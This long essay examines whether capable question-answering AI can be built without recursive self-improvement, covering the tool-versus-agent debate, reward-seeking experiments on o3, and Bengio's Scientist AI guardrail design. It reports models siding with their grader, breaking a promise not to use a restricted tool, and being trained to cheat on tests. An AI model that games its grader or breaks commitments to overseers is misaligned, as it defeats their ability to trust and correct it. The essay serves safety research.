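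Keeping AI out of the research breaks the feedback loop whatever the value of *r*, and the main drawback is delay. Increasing the time horizon from 27 hours in November 2026 to a full working year takes roughly six doublings. On Tadepalli's figures, larger training runs would provide about half of these if computing power kept growing as before. Software would have to become about eight times as efficient to provide the rest. Assuming β = 0.5 and a first doubling time of 7.6 months, a human research staff of constant size would need a little under three years to achieve that. This estimate is very rough and covers only the kinds of task that METR measures, but it suggests the delay would be years rather than generations.

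Holding compute fixed might not prevent a rapid takeoff. The growth model already assumes fixed chips, and the loop still explodes if *r* is above 1 and researchers can easily make up for missing experiments. A limit on chips works much better if σ is low. It would also make the initial jump smaller by restricting how many AI researchers a company could run. But it would rule out the larger training runs that have supplied about half of past progress, so the oracle would take longer to build. Without a limit, compute would keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3 times a year, and better AI earns money that pays for more chips. That wider loop could accelerate progress even if *r* were below 1, though building factories and power stations takes much longer than changing software.

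Developers might also reach the capability they need before AI can do AI research on its own. In mathematics they arguably did, since AI was proving famous theorems in late 2026 while METR still judged that it could not make major contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. This is harder for a general oracle. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. After six doublings, less than 0.5% of the work that only people can do today would be left, or about 10% with his lowest value for the key parameter.

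Those figures assume that a task's length determines how hard it is for AI, which is doubtful for work that depends on judgment. Even so, an oracle that could replace months of expert work in most fields could probably do most AI research too. It would contribute to the feedback loop of AI improving AI only if someone asked it research questions and used the answers to build its successor.

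## Does a strong question answerer have to pursue goals?

If a capable oracle has no aims of its own, it contributes to the next AI system only if someone uses its answers to build that system. Some writers have argued, however, that no system can answer hard questions well without pursuing goals. If they are right, developers who built a capable oracle without self-improvement would still end up with an agent.

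### Goals for thinking

Yudkowsky argues in *Dreams of Friendliness* that almost every way of arranging the bits in a computer's memory produces nonsense. Very few arrangements produce superintelligent answers, and he thought that only a goal could steer all the choices needed to reach one.

Yudkowsky suspected that people miss this because they don't notice most of their own goals. Someone who hears "What time is it?" and answers "7:30" doesn't feel they wanted anything. But they relied on a brain that evolution had shaped, a watch they had bought, and the ability to turn their head, which they had learned as a baby. He didn't mind if people quibbled over the word "goal", as long as they accepted that powerful optimisation had to come from somewhere.

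A watch is a very improbable arrangement of matter, and it answers one question extremely well, but it has no goal of telling the time. The watchmaker did the optimising. Pretraining does much the same for a language model, and the finished model need not have a goal of predicting well. A system's improbability is good evidence that something selected it for its answers, but not that the system itself has goals.

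Pretraining also gives a model no reason to influence anyone. The text already exists, so no prediction can change which token comes next, and a model can lower its penalty only by predicting better. Suppose developers reward an oracle whenever its published malaria forecasts come true. If it predicts an outbreak in one district, the ministry may send bed nets there, which changes the result. Training would then favour forecasts that help make themselves true, even though nobody intended to reward influence.

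### Gwern's case for agents

The pseudonymous writer Gwern made the best-known argument that agents will outcompete oracles in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Gwern argues that agents will be more intelligent than oracles and worth more to their owners.

The first half begins with a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, and whenever acting does help, the agent is better.

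Gwern then lists places where it helps. During a calculation, a system can choose which parts of the input to focus on and how long to continue. During training, it can choose which examples to learn from and how much to change after each one. It can also choose features of its own design, such as the arrangement of its layers, and which experiment to run next.

The gain from such choices can be very large. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest of 1,000 doses of an insecticide that kills a resistant mosquito, and knows that the highest dose works. It needs 999 tests to be sure of the answer if it has to fix them all in advance, but only ten if it can choose each dose after seeing the previous result, because it can start in the middle and rule out half of the remaining doses each time. Most gains are smaller. Gwern mentions improvements of 50% or more for studies that shift their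 samples towards whatever proves hardest to estimate.

The second half of the argument is economic. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes per decision, faster software can at most double the system's speed. The person may also make the results worse. In contests that paired people with chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Gwern writes that by about 2007, the human partner's mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, were deciding more and more games. Customers also tend to want the result rather than advice. A driver uses Google Maps to get somewhere, and would usually be happy not to drive at all.

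Even if the economic half of the argument is correct, it only means that oracles would be unpopular. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, responded to it in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*. He argued that however safe an AI people build, someone will be tempted to build a stronger and less safe one, so society will have to agree to stop somewhere. It might as well stop at oracles, which could already develop new technology and help people think. An outside auditor would have some chance of checking a rule that an AI may only put pixels on a screen, while a rule about how much influence an agent may have would be much vaguer. A rogue employee would also probably need to do more work to make a dangerous agent from an oracle than from an agent that asks for permission.

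Byrnes's first reply was that if an oracle turned out too weak, people could ask it how to build a better one. A developer who wants to avoid bootstrapping can't do this. Byrnes also assumed that someone had already worked out how to make a safe oracle, so he didn't address the first half of Gwern's argument. He marked the post "low confidence", and in 2022 he added that it contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

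### Choosing a calculation and wanting an outcome

Much of the first half of the argument can be true without oracles becoming dangerous. The laboratory's halving rule chooses every test after the first based on earlier results, but it has no desire to kill mosquitoes. AlphaZero chooses which positions to examine, and this search makes it far stronger, but those choices aim only at a high score that depends on the board. Training never rewarded AlphaZero for finding weaker opponents or for keeping itself switched on.

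An oracle that decides how long to think about malaria is choosing between calculations. If it also decides which villages to survey, it needs some effect on the world, but a health ministry can read the request and send its own team. The oracle doesn't have to prefer that malaria declines, or that the ministry takes its advice, in either case. Removing the person who approves the survey would also save little time. If the survey takes three weeks and approval takes a day, it would save one day in 22.

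Gwern argues that no sharp boundary separates an algorithm from its environment. Google Maps only displays routes, but so many drivers follow them that it changes the traffic it predicts. Any oracle that people listen to has a similar effect. For a developer, though, it is more useful to ask what the training score depends on. A system scored against a fixed answer key gains nothing by changing the world, but one scored on what people do after reading its answers can raise its score by influencing them.

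Another reply to Gwern, defended by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, is that tools and agents will specialise. On this view, people will build agents because they are useful, but training on a fixed body of data turns computation into intelligence so efficiently that it will supply most of the intelligence in agents as well as tools. Reinforcement learning would only adapt the result to a particular job.

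DeepSeek's figures for R1-Zero partly support Barak. The company used about 2.8 million chip-hours to train the base model on fixed data and about 101,000 for the reinforcement learning, or 3.5% of the total. But the reinforcement learning raised the model's score on the AIME competition from 16% to 78%. It has also taken a growing share of training since then, so Barak's view fits the models of 2023 better than those of 2026.

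### A plan that includes the planner

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Thinking inside the box*, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool could lead its users to create an agent even if it had no goals of its own. Suppose the ministry asks for the best plan to eliminate malaria with the resources it has. One of those resources is the AI, which is smarter than anyone on the staff. For almost any goal, a plan that uses the AI as an agent will score higher than one that leaves it idle, and the advantage grows as the AI gets smarter. The plan might not make this role obvious. It could be a long list of sensible steps that end with the ministry consulting the AI about everything and always following its advice.

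One commenter objected that a tool told to do something finite and then stop will stop. Google Maps, for example, doesn't send you to Timbuktu when you ask the way to Tunbridge Wells. The reply was that a tool can propose a plan and then stop, and the plan can still be one that turns the tool into an agent.

Armstrong's argument depends on how people phrase the question. Karnofsky's sketch of an oracle went through a fixed list of actions. If the list contains only bed nets, spraying and draining marshes, the program can't recommend putting itself in charge. An oracle that only predicts the consequences of plans people bring to it is equally limited. The drawback is that the best plan may be one nobody thought of. If a ministry asks for plans of any kind, it has to notice when the AI has given itself a role. Someone also has to carry the plan out, so the problem is more about what people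 do with the answers than about the oracle's goals.

### Karnofsky's prediction, fourteen years on

In his 2012 criticism of SIAI, Karnofsky argued that a tool with general intelligence was possible and that it "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work", because every application he knew of worked that way. Even Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could have displayed its best candidate answers with a score for each and left the choice to a person. In nearly all software, programmers could separate calculating the best action from carrying it out.

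Eleven years later, in a LessWrong discussion called *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, one commenter thought Karnofsky deserved credit for partly foreseeing systems like ChatGPT. But the commenter thought Gwern was winning in the end, because companies were turning those systems into agents as fast as they could.

Another commenter recalled a 2017 thought experiment about telling an AI to fill a cauldron. It was meant to show how hard it is to give an AI even a simple goal safely, since a machine that maximised the chance of a full cauldron might flood the room and resist being switched off. By 2023 one could imagine a robot running a language model that would just fill the cauldron and stop. Following an instruction sensibly is a form of goal pursuit, but a much milder one than early writers usually had in mind.

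Karnofsky was right that question answerers would come before agents. From GPT-3 until about 2024, the strongest general systems did little besides answer questions. But he was wrong if he meant that advanced AI would stay that way. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the commercial reasons for the shift to agents: users wanted them, investors were excited about them, and in January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was predicting that they would "join the workforce" that year.

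He was also right that programmers can separate calculating from acting, since a developer can always run a language model without the loop that makes it an agent. The remaining question is how much worse the model's answers are without that loop.

### Where the best answers of 2026 came from

Tools can raise a model's scores without changing its weights. In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, access to tools such as a program for running code raised the model's score on AIME 2025 from 50% to 73% at low effort and from 93% to 98% at high effort. On Humanity's Last Exam, the score at high effort rose from 15% to 19%. Tools made almost no difference on graduate-level science questions. Tools help most when a question needs a lot of exact calculation and the model has little room to write out the steps.

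The hardest problems needed models that ran in a loop rather than replying once. About 10,000 agents worked together on the Navier–Stokes proof, and even the single agents behind most of OpenAI's October results worked for hours.

Gwern was therefore right that systems find better answers when they choose their own calculations. But people chose the problems, and the agents needed only to compute and communicate with other agents to solve them. Proving a theorem doesn't require a laboratory or depend on anyone's behaviour. These results are good evidence that a strong oracle needs to manage its own thinking, but they give almost no support to the claim that it needs preferences about the world.

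So an oracle could contain a team of agents and still give its users only an answer. Whether that is safe depends on what goals the agents learned in training.

### Learning to please the grader

In reinforcement learning, an automatic process called the grader scores a model's attempts. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, nobody can tell from a model's behavior whether it is trying to do what they want or is a reward-seeker, a model that tries to get a high score.

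Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The team, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made two copies of a model and trained each on about 9,000 invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader rewards one way of writing lists in Python while users prefer another. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then did ordinary programming tasks. If *f* is one of the two styles, the measure is

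grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader prefers *f* − rate of *f* when users prefer *f*.

The gap is zero for a model that ignores both parties and 100 percentage points for one that always sides with the grader.

The researchers avoided stating the grader's preference directly in the prompt because models often suspect that such a statement is a test. The researchers also learned from an early trial not to describe only one party's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. Describing two parties with conflicting preferences removes that ambiguity. To test the method, they trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

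They then applied it to several versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. Averaged over 14 programming tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The models' preferences among users, the leadership and EU law changed much less.

In a second experiment, the model couldn't both stay honest and finish its task. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. The figures show how often it broke the promise.

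| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that finishing scored well roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's odds by nearly 70. The late version had already broken its promise about that often before it read any of the documents, so the striking result is that it did so only 9% of the time when it believed that honesty scored well.

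Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. On one coding style, the grader gap was 33 points for gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, reports a far smaller change in a second model that Redwood had trained the same way but that had picked up a weaker tendency to cheat.

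These results come from unfinished models, and the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. It may also not appear in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's project during a training course, and Olmo 3 probably had far less reinforcement learning than o3. Still, the result suggests that a modest amount of such training does not always produce a reward-seeker.

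### Why varied training may favour it

A model can score well on one kind of task by learning a habit that works there, such as always checking a program's edge cases. Working out what the grader rewards, by contrast, applies to every kind of task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes how this may give the strategy an advantage, since training reinforces a widely useful pattern of thought in more situations.

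A toy calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose training has 1,000 rounds. Each round multiplies the weight of every strategy that works in that round's task by 1.01, and reward-seeking starts out a thousandth as common as the local habits. With only one kind of task, both strategies grow equally, and reward-seeking stays at 0.1%. If the same 1,000 rounds are split evenly between two kinds of task, each local habit is reinforced in 500 rounds while reward-seeking is reinforced in all 1,000, and it ends up at about 13%. With ten kinds of task, it reaches 89%.

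*Physics of RL* uses a more careful model of this type and also concludes that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, even if it starts out very rare. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues published a general framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more or less common during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces it as Trait Selection Decomposition and reports that the researchers tested it on real training runs. They offer it as a shared way to compare and test arguments about how traits spread, most of which have so far been qualitative.

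The toy calculation assumes that the general strategy works about as well in each task as the local habit. If reasoning about the grader takes up thinking time or often leads to wrong guesses, the local habits can do better. But developers want varied training tasks because they teach skills that carry over between subjects, and an oracle that covers many subjects needs that variety more than a narrow one does.

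### What it costs to avoid such training

A reward-seeking oracle has acquired a goal that nobody meant to give it. How much that matters depends on the grader. If a proof checker grades its answers, the oracle can earn reward only by producing a valid proof or exploiting a fault in the checker. If people or another model grade its plans for reducing malaria, it learns to write plans that look good to them. Nobody can be sure what it will do when no grader is present. Højmark and colleagues add that safety training might only teach such a model what its graders reward in the situations the training covers.

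The surest way to avoid the problem is to give up reinforcement learning, and METR's figures allow a rough estimate of how much that would slow progress. Before 2024, the time horizon of the best models grew about threefold a year, mostly through larger and better pretraining. If it had kept growing at that rate from GPT-4's five minutes in March 2023, it would have reached between four and five hours by November 2026. The actual figure was up to 27 hours. At the old rate, developers would reach 27 hours in mid-2028, about a year and a half later. They would reach 2,000 hours, a full working year, in about five and a half years, compared with 22 months at the current pace.

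Those numbers probably overstate what pretraining alone can do. GPT-4 itself had some reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the supply of good text is limited. An oracle that mainly combined known facts would lose little by relying on pretraining alone, but one meant for long mathematical arguments would lose a great deal, since that is where the reasoning models pulled ahead.

One less drastic option is the predictor Yoshua Bengio has proposed, which reasons about the world without goals of its own. Another is to use reinforcement learning only in a few subjects with exact verifiers and rely on pretraining for everything else. In the toy calculation, going from ten kinds of task to two cuts reward-seeking from 89% to 13%. The resulting oracle might be excellent at mathematics and programming, but it would have had no practice at the long reasoning that a month of expert work in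 public health requires.

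## What would a build path without recursive self-improvement look like?

Eric Drexler and Yoshua Bengio have each proposed ways to build very capable AI without creating an agent that directs its own improvement. None of their proposals is complete, but developers could combine parts of them with methods that already work.

### Drexler's compact learner

Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, wrote the 2015 report *MDL Intelligence Distillation* for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In it, he considered what to do if AI began improving itself before anyone knew how to control the result. He suggested confining the self-improving system and using it to produce a much smaller one. Developers would look for the most compact program that could still learn well. "MDL" stands for minimum description length, which measures the information in something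 by the length of its shortest complete description.

A small program has little room for hidden content. A model with 200 billion weights at one byte each takes up 200 gigabytes, which is 20,000 times the size of a 10-megabyte program. The small program could contain an excellent method of learning, but not a detailed picture of human society or an elaborate plan for manipulating it. Developers would then teach it only what its job required, so they would know roughly what information it had. Drexler called this distillation, although the small system receives an ability to learn rather than the larger system's answers.

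The proposal is of little use to a developer who wants to avoid recursive self-improvement, because it assumes that a self-improving system already exists. But people have since written something like the compact learner themselves. The core code for training a language model can fit in a few thousand lines and contains almost no facts about the world. The model learns those from text, which developers can choose. For example, they could leave out papers on machine learning, because an oracle for a health ministry doesn't need to know how to train neural networks. That would make the oracle worse at AI research, but probably not useless at it, since it would still learn mathematics and programming.

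### AI development as a set of services

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) starts from the observation that engineers build systems for particular tasks. It argues that superhuman ability across many fields could come from a large collection of these task-specific services, none with open-ended goals. If a ministry wanted malaria forecasts, one service might gather records, another design a forecasting model and a third test it. Each would stop when it finished its task, and people would decide what to do with the result.

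Drexler's account is a good explanation of how AI research could speed up without any program that rewrites itself, but it doesn't offer a way to prevent the speed-up. He expected AI services to take over AI development, including the work of improving the services that do it. That would still be recursive self-improvement, even if the work were spread across many separate services. To avoid it, a developer could still divide work into bounded tasks but leave the design of new AI to people.

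### Bengio's predictor and its data

In Karnofsky's 2011 sketch of an oracle, all the difficulty was in `prediction_function`. Bengio's Scientist AI is the most detailed proposal for what that function could be. Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop Scientist AI.

The central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which someone enters "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the Predictor returns 0.05.

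Ordinary pretraining doesn't distinguish what is true from what people say. If a million web pages contain the false claim that a spray kills mosquitoes, a language model learns to repeat it. The model also learns how people flatter, bargain and threaten, because it has to predict how their sentences continue.

LawZero therefore wants to rewrite the data before training, a step it calls contextualization. Direct measurements, program outputs and proved theorems become factual statements. Nearly everything else becomes a record of who said what, with the source and date. "The spray kills mosquitoes" becomes "The manufacturer's 2024 leaflet stated that the spray kills mosquitoes", which is true even if the spray is useless. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, explains that a flood of web pages saying the Earth is flat would then teach the model only about the people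 who wrote them.

Whether the spray works is an unknown that the Predictor has to infer. Whenever a record says that someone made a claim, the system has to consider the claim's truth as one possible explanation for why they made it. Users then ask their questions in the factual form to get the Predictor's own estimate, not an imitation of what a person would say.

### Learning to approximate a posterior

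The right answer, in this design, is the Bayesian posterior. This is the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting with a broad prior that favours simple explanations and updating it on the whole dataset. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, write it as

*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ),

where *y* is the statement, *x* is the context, *P*₀ is the prior and *D*ₙ is a dataset of *n* records.

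Suppose the spray has a 30% chance of working before any evidence. The manufacturer's leaflet would praise it 90% of the time if it worked and 60% of the time if it didn't, so the praise raises the probability only to 39%. An independent laboratory would report success 80% of the time if the spray worked and 10% of the time if it didn't, so a favourable report raises the probability from 39% to 84%.

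Calculating the posterior exactly would require weighing every possible explanation of every record, which would take far too long. A neural network instead learns to estimate it directly. The network's training objective, *J*, is zero only when all its answers match the posterior.

Nobody can look up the posterior, so training has to check whether the network's probabilities fit the records and one another. For example, the probability that the spray works, times the probability of a good report if it works, must equal the probability of a good report times the probability that the spray works given that report. If the network's figures give 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for the first product and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for the second, at least one of those four probabilities is wrong. Training can reduce the mismatch even if nobody knows which one. The 2026 paper sets out the properties that *J* must have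 but doesn't supply a finished training method.

The trained network, called the Predictor, can answer in a single pass, which suits an oracle that has to reply within seconds. For harder questions, a second network called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof sketch, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is. The system averages over several sets of proposals. The Explainer doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the Predictor supplies all the probabilities. During training, the Explainer's proposals help improve the Predictor's single-pass answers.

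The Predictor can judge a malaria plan but doesn't write one, so the ministry's staff or another program would have to propose plans for it to compare. Yudkowsky's Rubik's Cube objection still applies, because a perfect judge of plans is not much use until something finds good ones.

### Training that ignores consequences

LawZero requires that training never reward the Predictor for what happens after people read its answers, so that it has no reason to make its own forecasts come true. LawZero calls this requirement consequence invariance.

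The dataset stays fixed throughout a training run. Developers are not allowed to reward or select a version of the Predictor because of the effects of its answers, and they must use the fixed data even when choosing between saved copies. If a ministry acts on a forecast, the outcome can go into the dataset for a later run as an ordinary record. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long-term scheme harder to carry out.

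The Predictor still has to account for how its forecasts affect the outcome. Suppose an outbreak has an 80% chance if the published forecast is zero, and for every ten percentage points in the forecast, the ministry sends enough bed nets to cut the chance by five points. If the system publishes *q*, the real chance becomes 0.8 − 0.5*q*. Only a forecast of about 53% is still accurate after the ministry responds.

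The Predictor learns to predict what would happen if the system published any given number, but training doesn't reward it for favoring one outcome. If several forecasts would each be self-fulfilling, ordinary code outside the Predictor chooses between them using written rules that people can inspect. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions is an open problem.

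Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically, using relabellings of future events that leave the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same under every such relabelling, and they prove that the exact posterior has this property.

In one of their examples, a number moves up or down at random, and published forecasts can influence its direction. A consequence-invariant predictor can't steer the number to 5 from every starting point, because any pull towards 5 comes with an equal pull towards −5. But it could steer the number to zero, since swapping up and down leaves that goal unchanged. So consequence invariance rules out many hidden goals, but not all.

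A guardrail uses the Predictor to decide whether to release each answer. The Predictor estimates how much the answer would increase the chance of a harm the designers have specified, compared with giving no answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of working but estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the guardrail withholds the figure.

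### The theorem of 2026

The paper's main theorem gives an upper bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor is dangerous if, even with the guardrail in place, its answers would raise the chance of the specified harm by more than an allowed amount.

Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors into narrow bands according to their score on *J*, so that those in the same band are about equally far from the posterior. At every step of training,

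chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the weights are random. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion.

The proof is only a few lines long because it assumes that a limit *C* exists. The theorem is reassuring only if *C* and *R* are both small, which the paper argues for but doesn't prove.

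According to the argument about *R*, serious harm would take many coordinated errors. For example, a Predictor used as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to wrongly approve 100 crucial replies to each of 100 healthy users to cause them severe harm. If 1% of Predictors made each mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a network's mistakes often have a common cause. A Predictor that overlooks gradual psychological harm could approve all 10,000 replies for the same reason. If one Predictor in a thousand had that flaw, *R* would be at least a thousandth. The paper's appendix describes a similar problem: the argument can fail if the network can make the harmful errors without worsening its score much.

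The argument about *C* is that the training signal doesn't depend on harm, so training doesn't directly favour dangerous Predictors. It could still favour them indirectly, if a feature that improves the score also tends to make a Predictor dangerous. Nobody can calculate *C* or *R* for a real network. Researchers could refute a claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find them wouldn't confirm the claim.

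The safety case also requires the prior and the data to be neutral. The guardrail has to work over a long series of answers, because many small risks can add up to a large one. Safety is relative to the posterior, so the system may miss a hazard that the data don't reveal. The argument doesn't cover isolated honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, questions designed to trick the system, or several Predictors that interact.

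It also doesn't prevent anyone from using the Predictor in an agent, as the abstract acknowledges. A trivial "master program" like Tallinn's would be enough to do that. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the organisation is now researching how to extend the design to agents.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which originally proposed Scientist AI, also lists helping to build even smarter AI as one of its three main uses. If developers used a Predictor to find out which training method would work best, it would be doing AI research, even if it had no preference about the result. So while Scientist AI is meant to avoid hidden goals, its developers would need a separate rule to avoid recursive self-improvement.

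### What LawZero has built and tested

The 2026 paper reports no experiments, and it gives requirements for the software that would rewrite the data but no algorithm. LawZero's *Research* page describes one experiment, which used existing language models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The researchers disturbed a model's internal calculations at one sentence and asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models often identified it perfectly. The result matters for safety because a model that can tell when it is in training might behave differently then, but the experiment doesn't test the Scientist AI design.

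In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components at scale. Be Giant's November magazine article *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

The first product will be a guardrail for other companies' AI. This is easier than being an oracle, because a guardrail can block any action it is unsure about, while an oracle has to answer the question to be useful. A good guardrail in 2027 would therefore be only weak evidence that the same design could match months of expert work.

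### Doubts about accuracy

Users would ask the Predictor whether things are true, but most of its data would only show what people said. Bengio and colleagues reply that every recorded claim gives the system practice, because it has to consider whether the claim is true. They expect it to favor the truth, since one fact can explain many records. If the spray works, that explains the leaflet, the laboratory report and the fall in malaria cases, whereas a theory based on each writer's motives needs a separate explanation for each.

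This is less convincing when many people share the same mistake. For decades most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, until researchers in the 1980s found that a bacterium causes most of them. A dataset from 1980 would have contained thousands of consistent statements based on the same false belief, which would have explained them as well as a fact would. The Predictor would have needed enough direct measurements to detect the error. Bengio and colleagues present their expectation as an assumption for researchers to test.

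The meanings of the internal statements might also change. "The spray works" could drift towards "experts say the spray works", which fits nearly all the same records. In a recorded talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) named this kind of drift when an audience member asked which part of the programme might be hardest. He had arguments that it shouldn't happen but couldn't completely rule it out. He suggested testing whether the statements keep the meanings that an ordinary language model would give them.

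Another audience member worried that attackers could manipulate the rewriting step. Bengio replied that developers would be very careful about which data they labelled as fact, and would record everything doubtful as a particular source's claim. This is a good defence against false web pages but, as the 2026 paper concedes, it doesn't stop an attack on the rewriting software itself.

The Predictor might also contain knowledge that its answers leave out. Bengio accepts this but argues that, with enough data and computation, people could trust any answer it gave with high confidence. That might be enough for safety, but an oracle could meet that condition without answering the questions people most want answered.

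### Doubts about cost and timing

Bengio and colleagues don't want to start from an existing language model, because their guarantees depend on training on rewritten data. LawZero would therefore have to repeat the expensive pretraining that AI companies have already done.

The rewriting itself should be fairly cheap. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. A model with 10 billion weights would process about 30 trillion tokens to read and rewrite that much text. At two operations per weight, this takes

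2 × 10¹⁰ × 3 × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²³ operations,

which is less than 1% of a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A better rewriter with 200 billion active weights would use about 12%. Getting the labels right is probably a bigger problem than paying for them.

The computing power needed for the new training method is harder to predict, because the Explainer has to make proposals throughout training. If training took ten times as much computing power, the Predictor would be about a year behind ordinary models, given the tenfold yearly growth in effective computing power that Genewein and colleagues estimated. A thousandfold increase would put it about three years behind.

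Researchers could test LawZero's method early by using it to train an existing language model further, as Bengio and colleagues suggest. The resulting model wouldn't have the same safety case, but the experiment would show whether the method makes a model's reasoning more accurate.

Another concern is that a system that can't act may be slower than one that can run experiments and gather data for itself. Bengio and colleagues answer that people or separate, inspectable code can do those jobs and pass the results to the Predictor. That seems workable when an experiment takes weeks anyway.

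LawZero has said that its design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but the paper says that competitive performance depends on assumptions it hasn't established. Competitors are well ahead for now, since their models were proving famous theorems a year before LawZero expected to demonstrate a product.

### A path in six stages

Developers could build an oracle with current methods instead of waiting for Scientist AI. The main rule would be that AI may supply answers for a model to learn from, but people decide how to train the model. The table applies this rule to each stage. The "fixed assistant" is a coding model that the developers choose at the start and never upgrade.

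| Stage | Who does the work | AI help allowed | What would cross into recursive self-improvement | How one would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | People choose the sources and write the labelling rules | Sorting, translating and labelling text | AI chooses data to make the next model better at AI research | Auditors check samples and see who proposed each change |
| Pretraining | Engineers choose the design and run the training | Routine code from the fixed assistant, and warnings when a run fails | AI designs and tests new training methods | Progress speeds up without more staff or chips |
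| Training on checked answers | People write the verifiers and choose the subjects | The model's own attempts, and practice problems it sets | The model changes its scoring rules or practises AI research | Scores rise on the verifier but not on a hidden test |
| Slow answering | People choose the questions | Long reasoning by many cooperating copies | Developers ask how to improve the oracle and use the answers | Logs show questions about AI training |
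| Distillation to seconds | Engineers train a fast model on checked answers from the slow one | All the worked answers | The fast model helps design the next slow model | Access records show a new model working on training code |
| Frozen release | People test and approve the model | Answers to users' questions | The model updates itself, or its advice shapes its successor | The weights no longer match a published digital fingerprint |

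The path includes a good deal of bootstrapping. Developers could even repeat the slow-answering and distillation stages several times, as in AlphaZero, without recursive self-improvement, because the system would not research how to build itself.

Small breaches would be hard to notice. An engineer might ask the coding assistant why a training run had failed and accept a fix that turned out to be a better training method. A few hundred such fixes could amount to a research programme. Reviewers would struggle to catch all of them, which is a good reason to keep the assistant unchanged.

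A fixed assistant can speed up research, but its help doesn't compound. Suppose it raises total research effort to ten times what people could supply alone. With the growth model's earlier figures (λ = 0.6, β = 0.5, and software efficiency tripling every year beforehand) and no new chips, the results are:

| Gain in software efficiency | People alone | Fixed assistant | Each new model joins the research |
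|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 2.8 years | 8 months | 5 months |
| 1,000 times | 47 years | 12 years | 14 months |

For the first eightfold gain, the fixed assistant is nearly as good as the full loop. The loop becomes much better only later, when new ideas would be hard for people or a fixed assistant to find. A developer who needs only a modest improvement to reach a useful oracle would therefore lose little by freezing the assistant. The calculation ignores shortages of compute for experiments and assumes that the assistant's one-off contribution isn't large enough to cause a rapid takeoff by itself.

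### The price in time

A stricter developer might refuse all AI help with research and coding. If AI makes research *f* times as fast, a project that takes 18 months with AI takes 18*f* months without it. The table applies this formula to the earlier estimates of Anthropic's acceleration, first assuming that AI caused all of it and then using METR's guess that AI caused about 80%.

| Estimated acceleration | Time without AI, if AI caused all of it | Time without AI, if AI caused 80% of the increase |
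|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest) | 20 months | 19 months |
| 1.4 (with other companies' models) | 25 months | 23 months |
| 1.9 (METR's main estimate) | 34 months | 29 months |
| 2.9 (highest) | 52 months | 38 months |

METR's main estimate is that giving up AI help would add 11 to 16 months to the project. The full range is about one month to almost three years.

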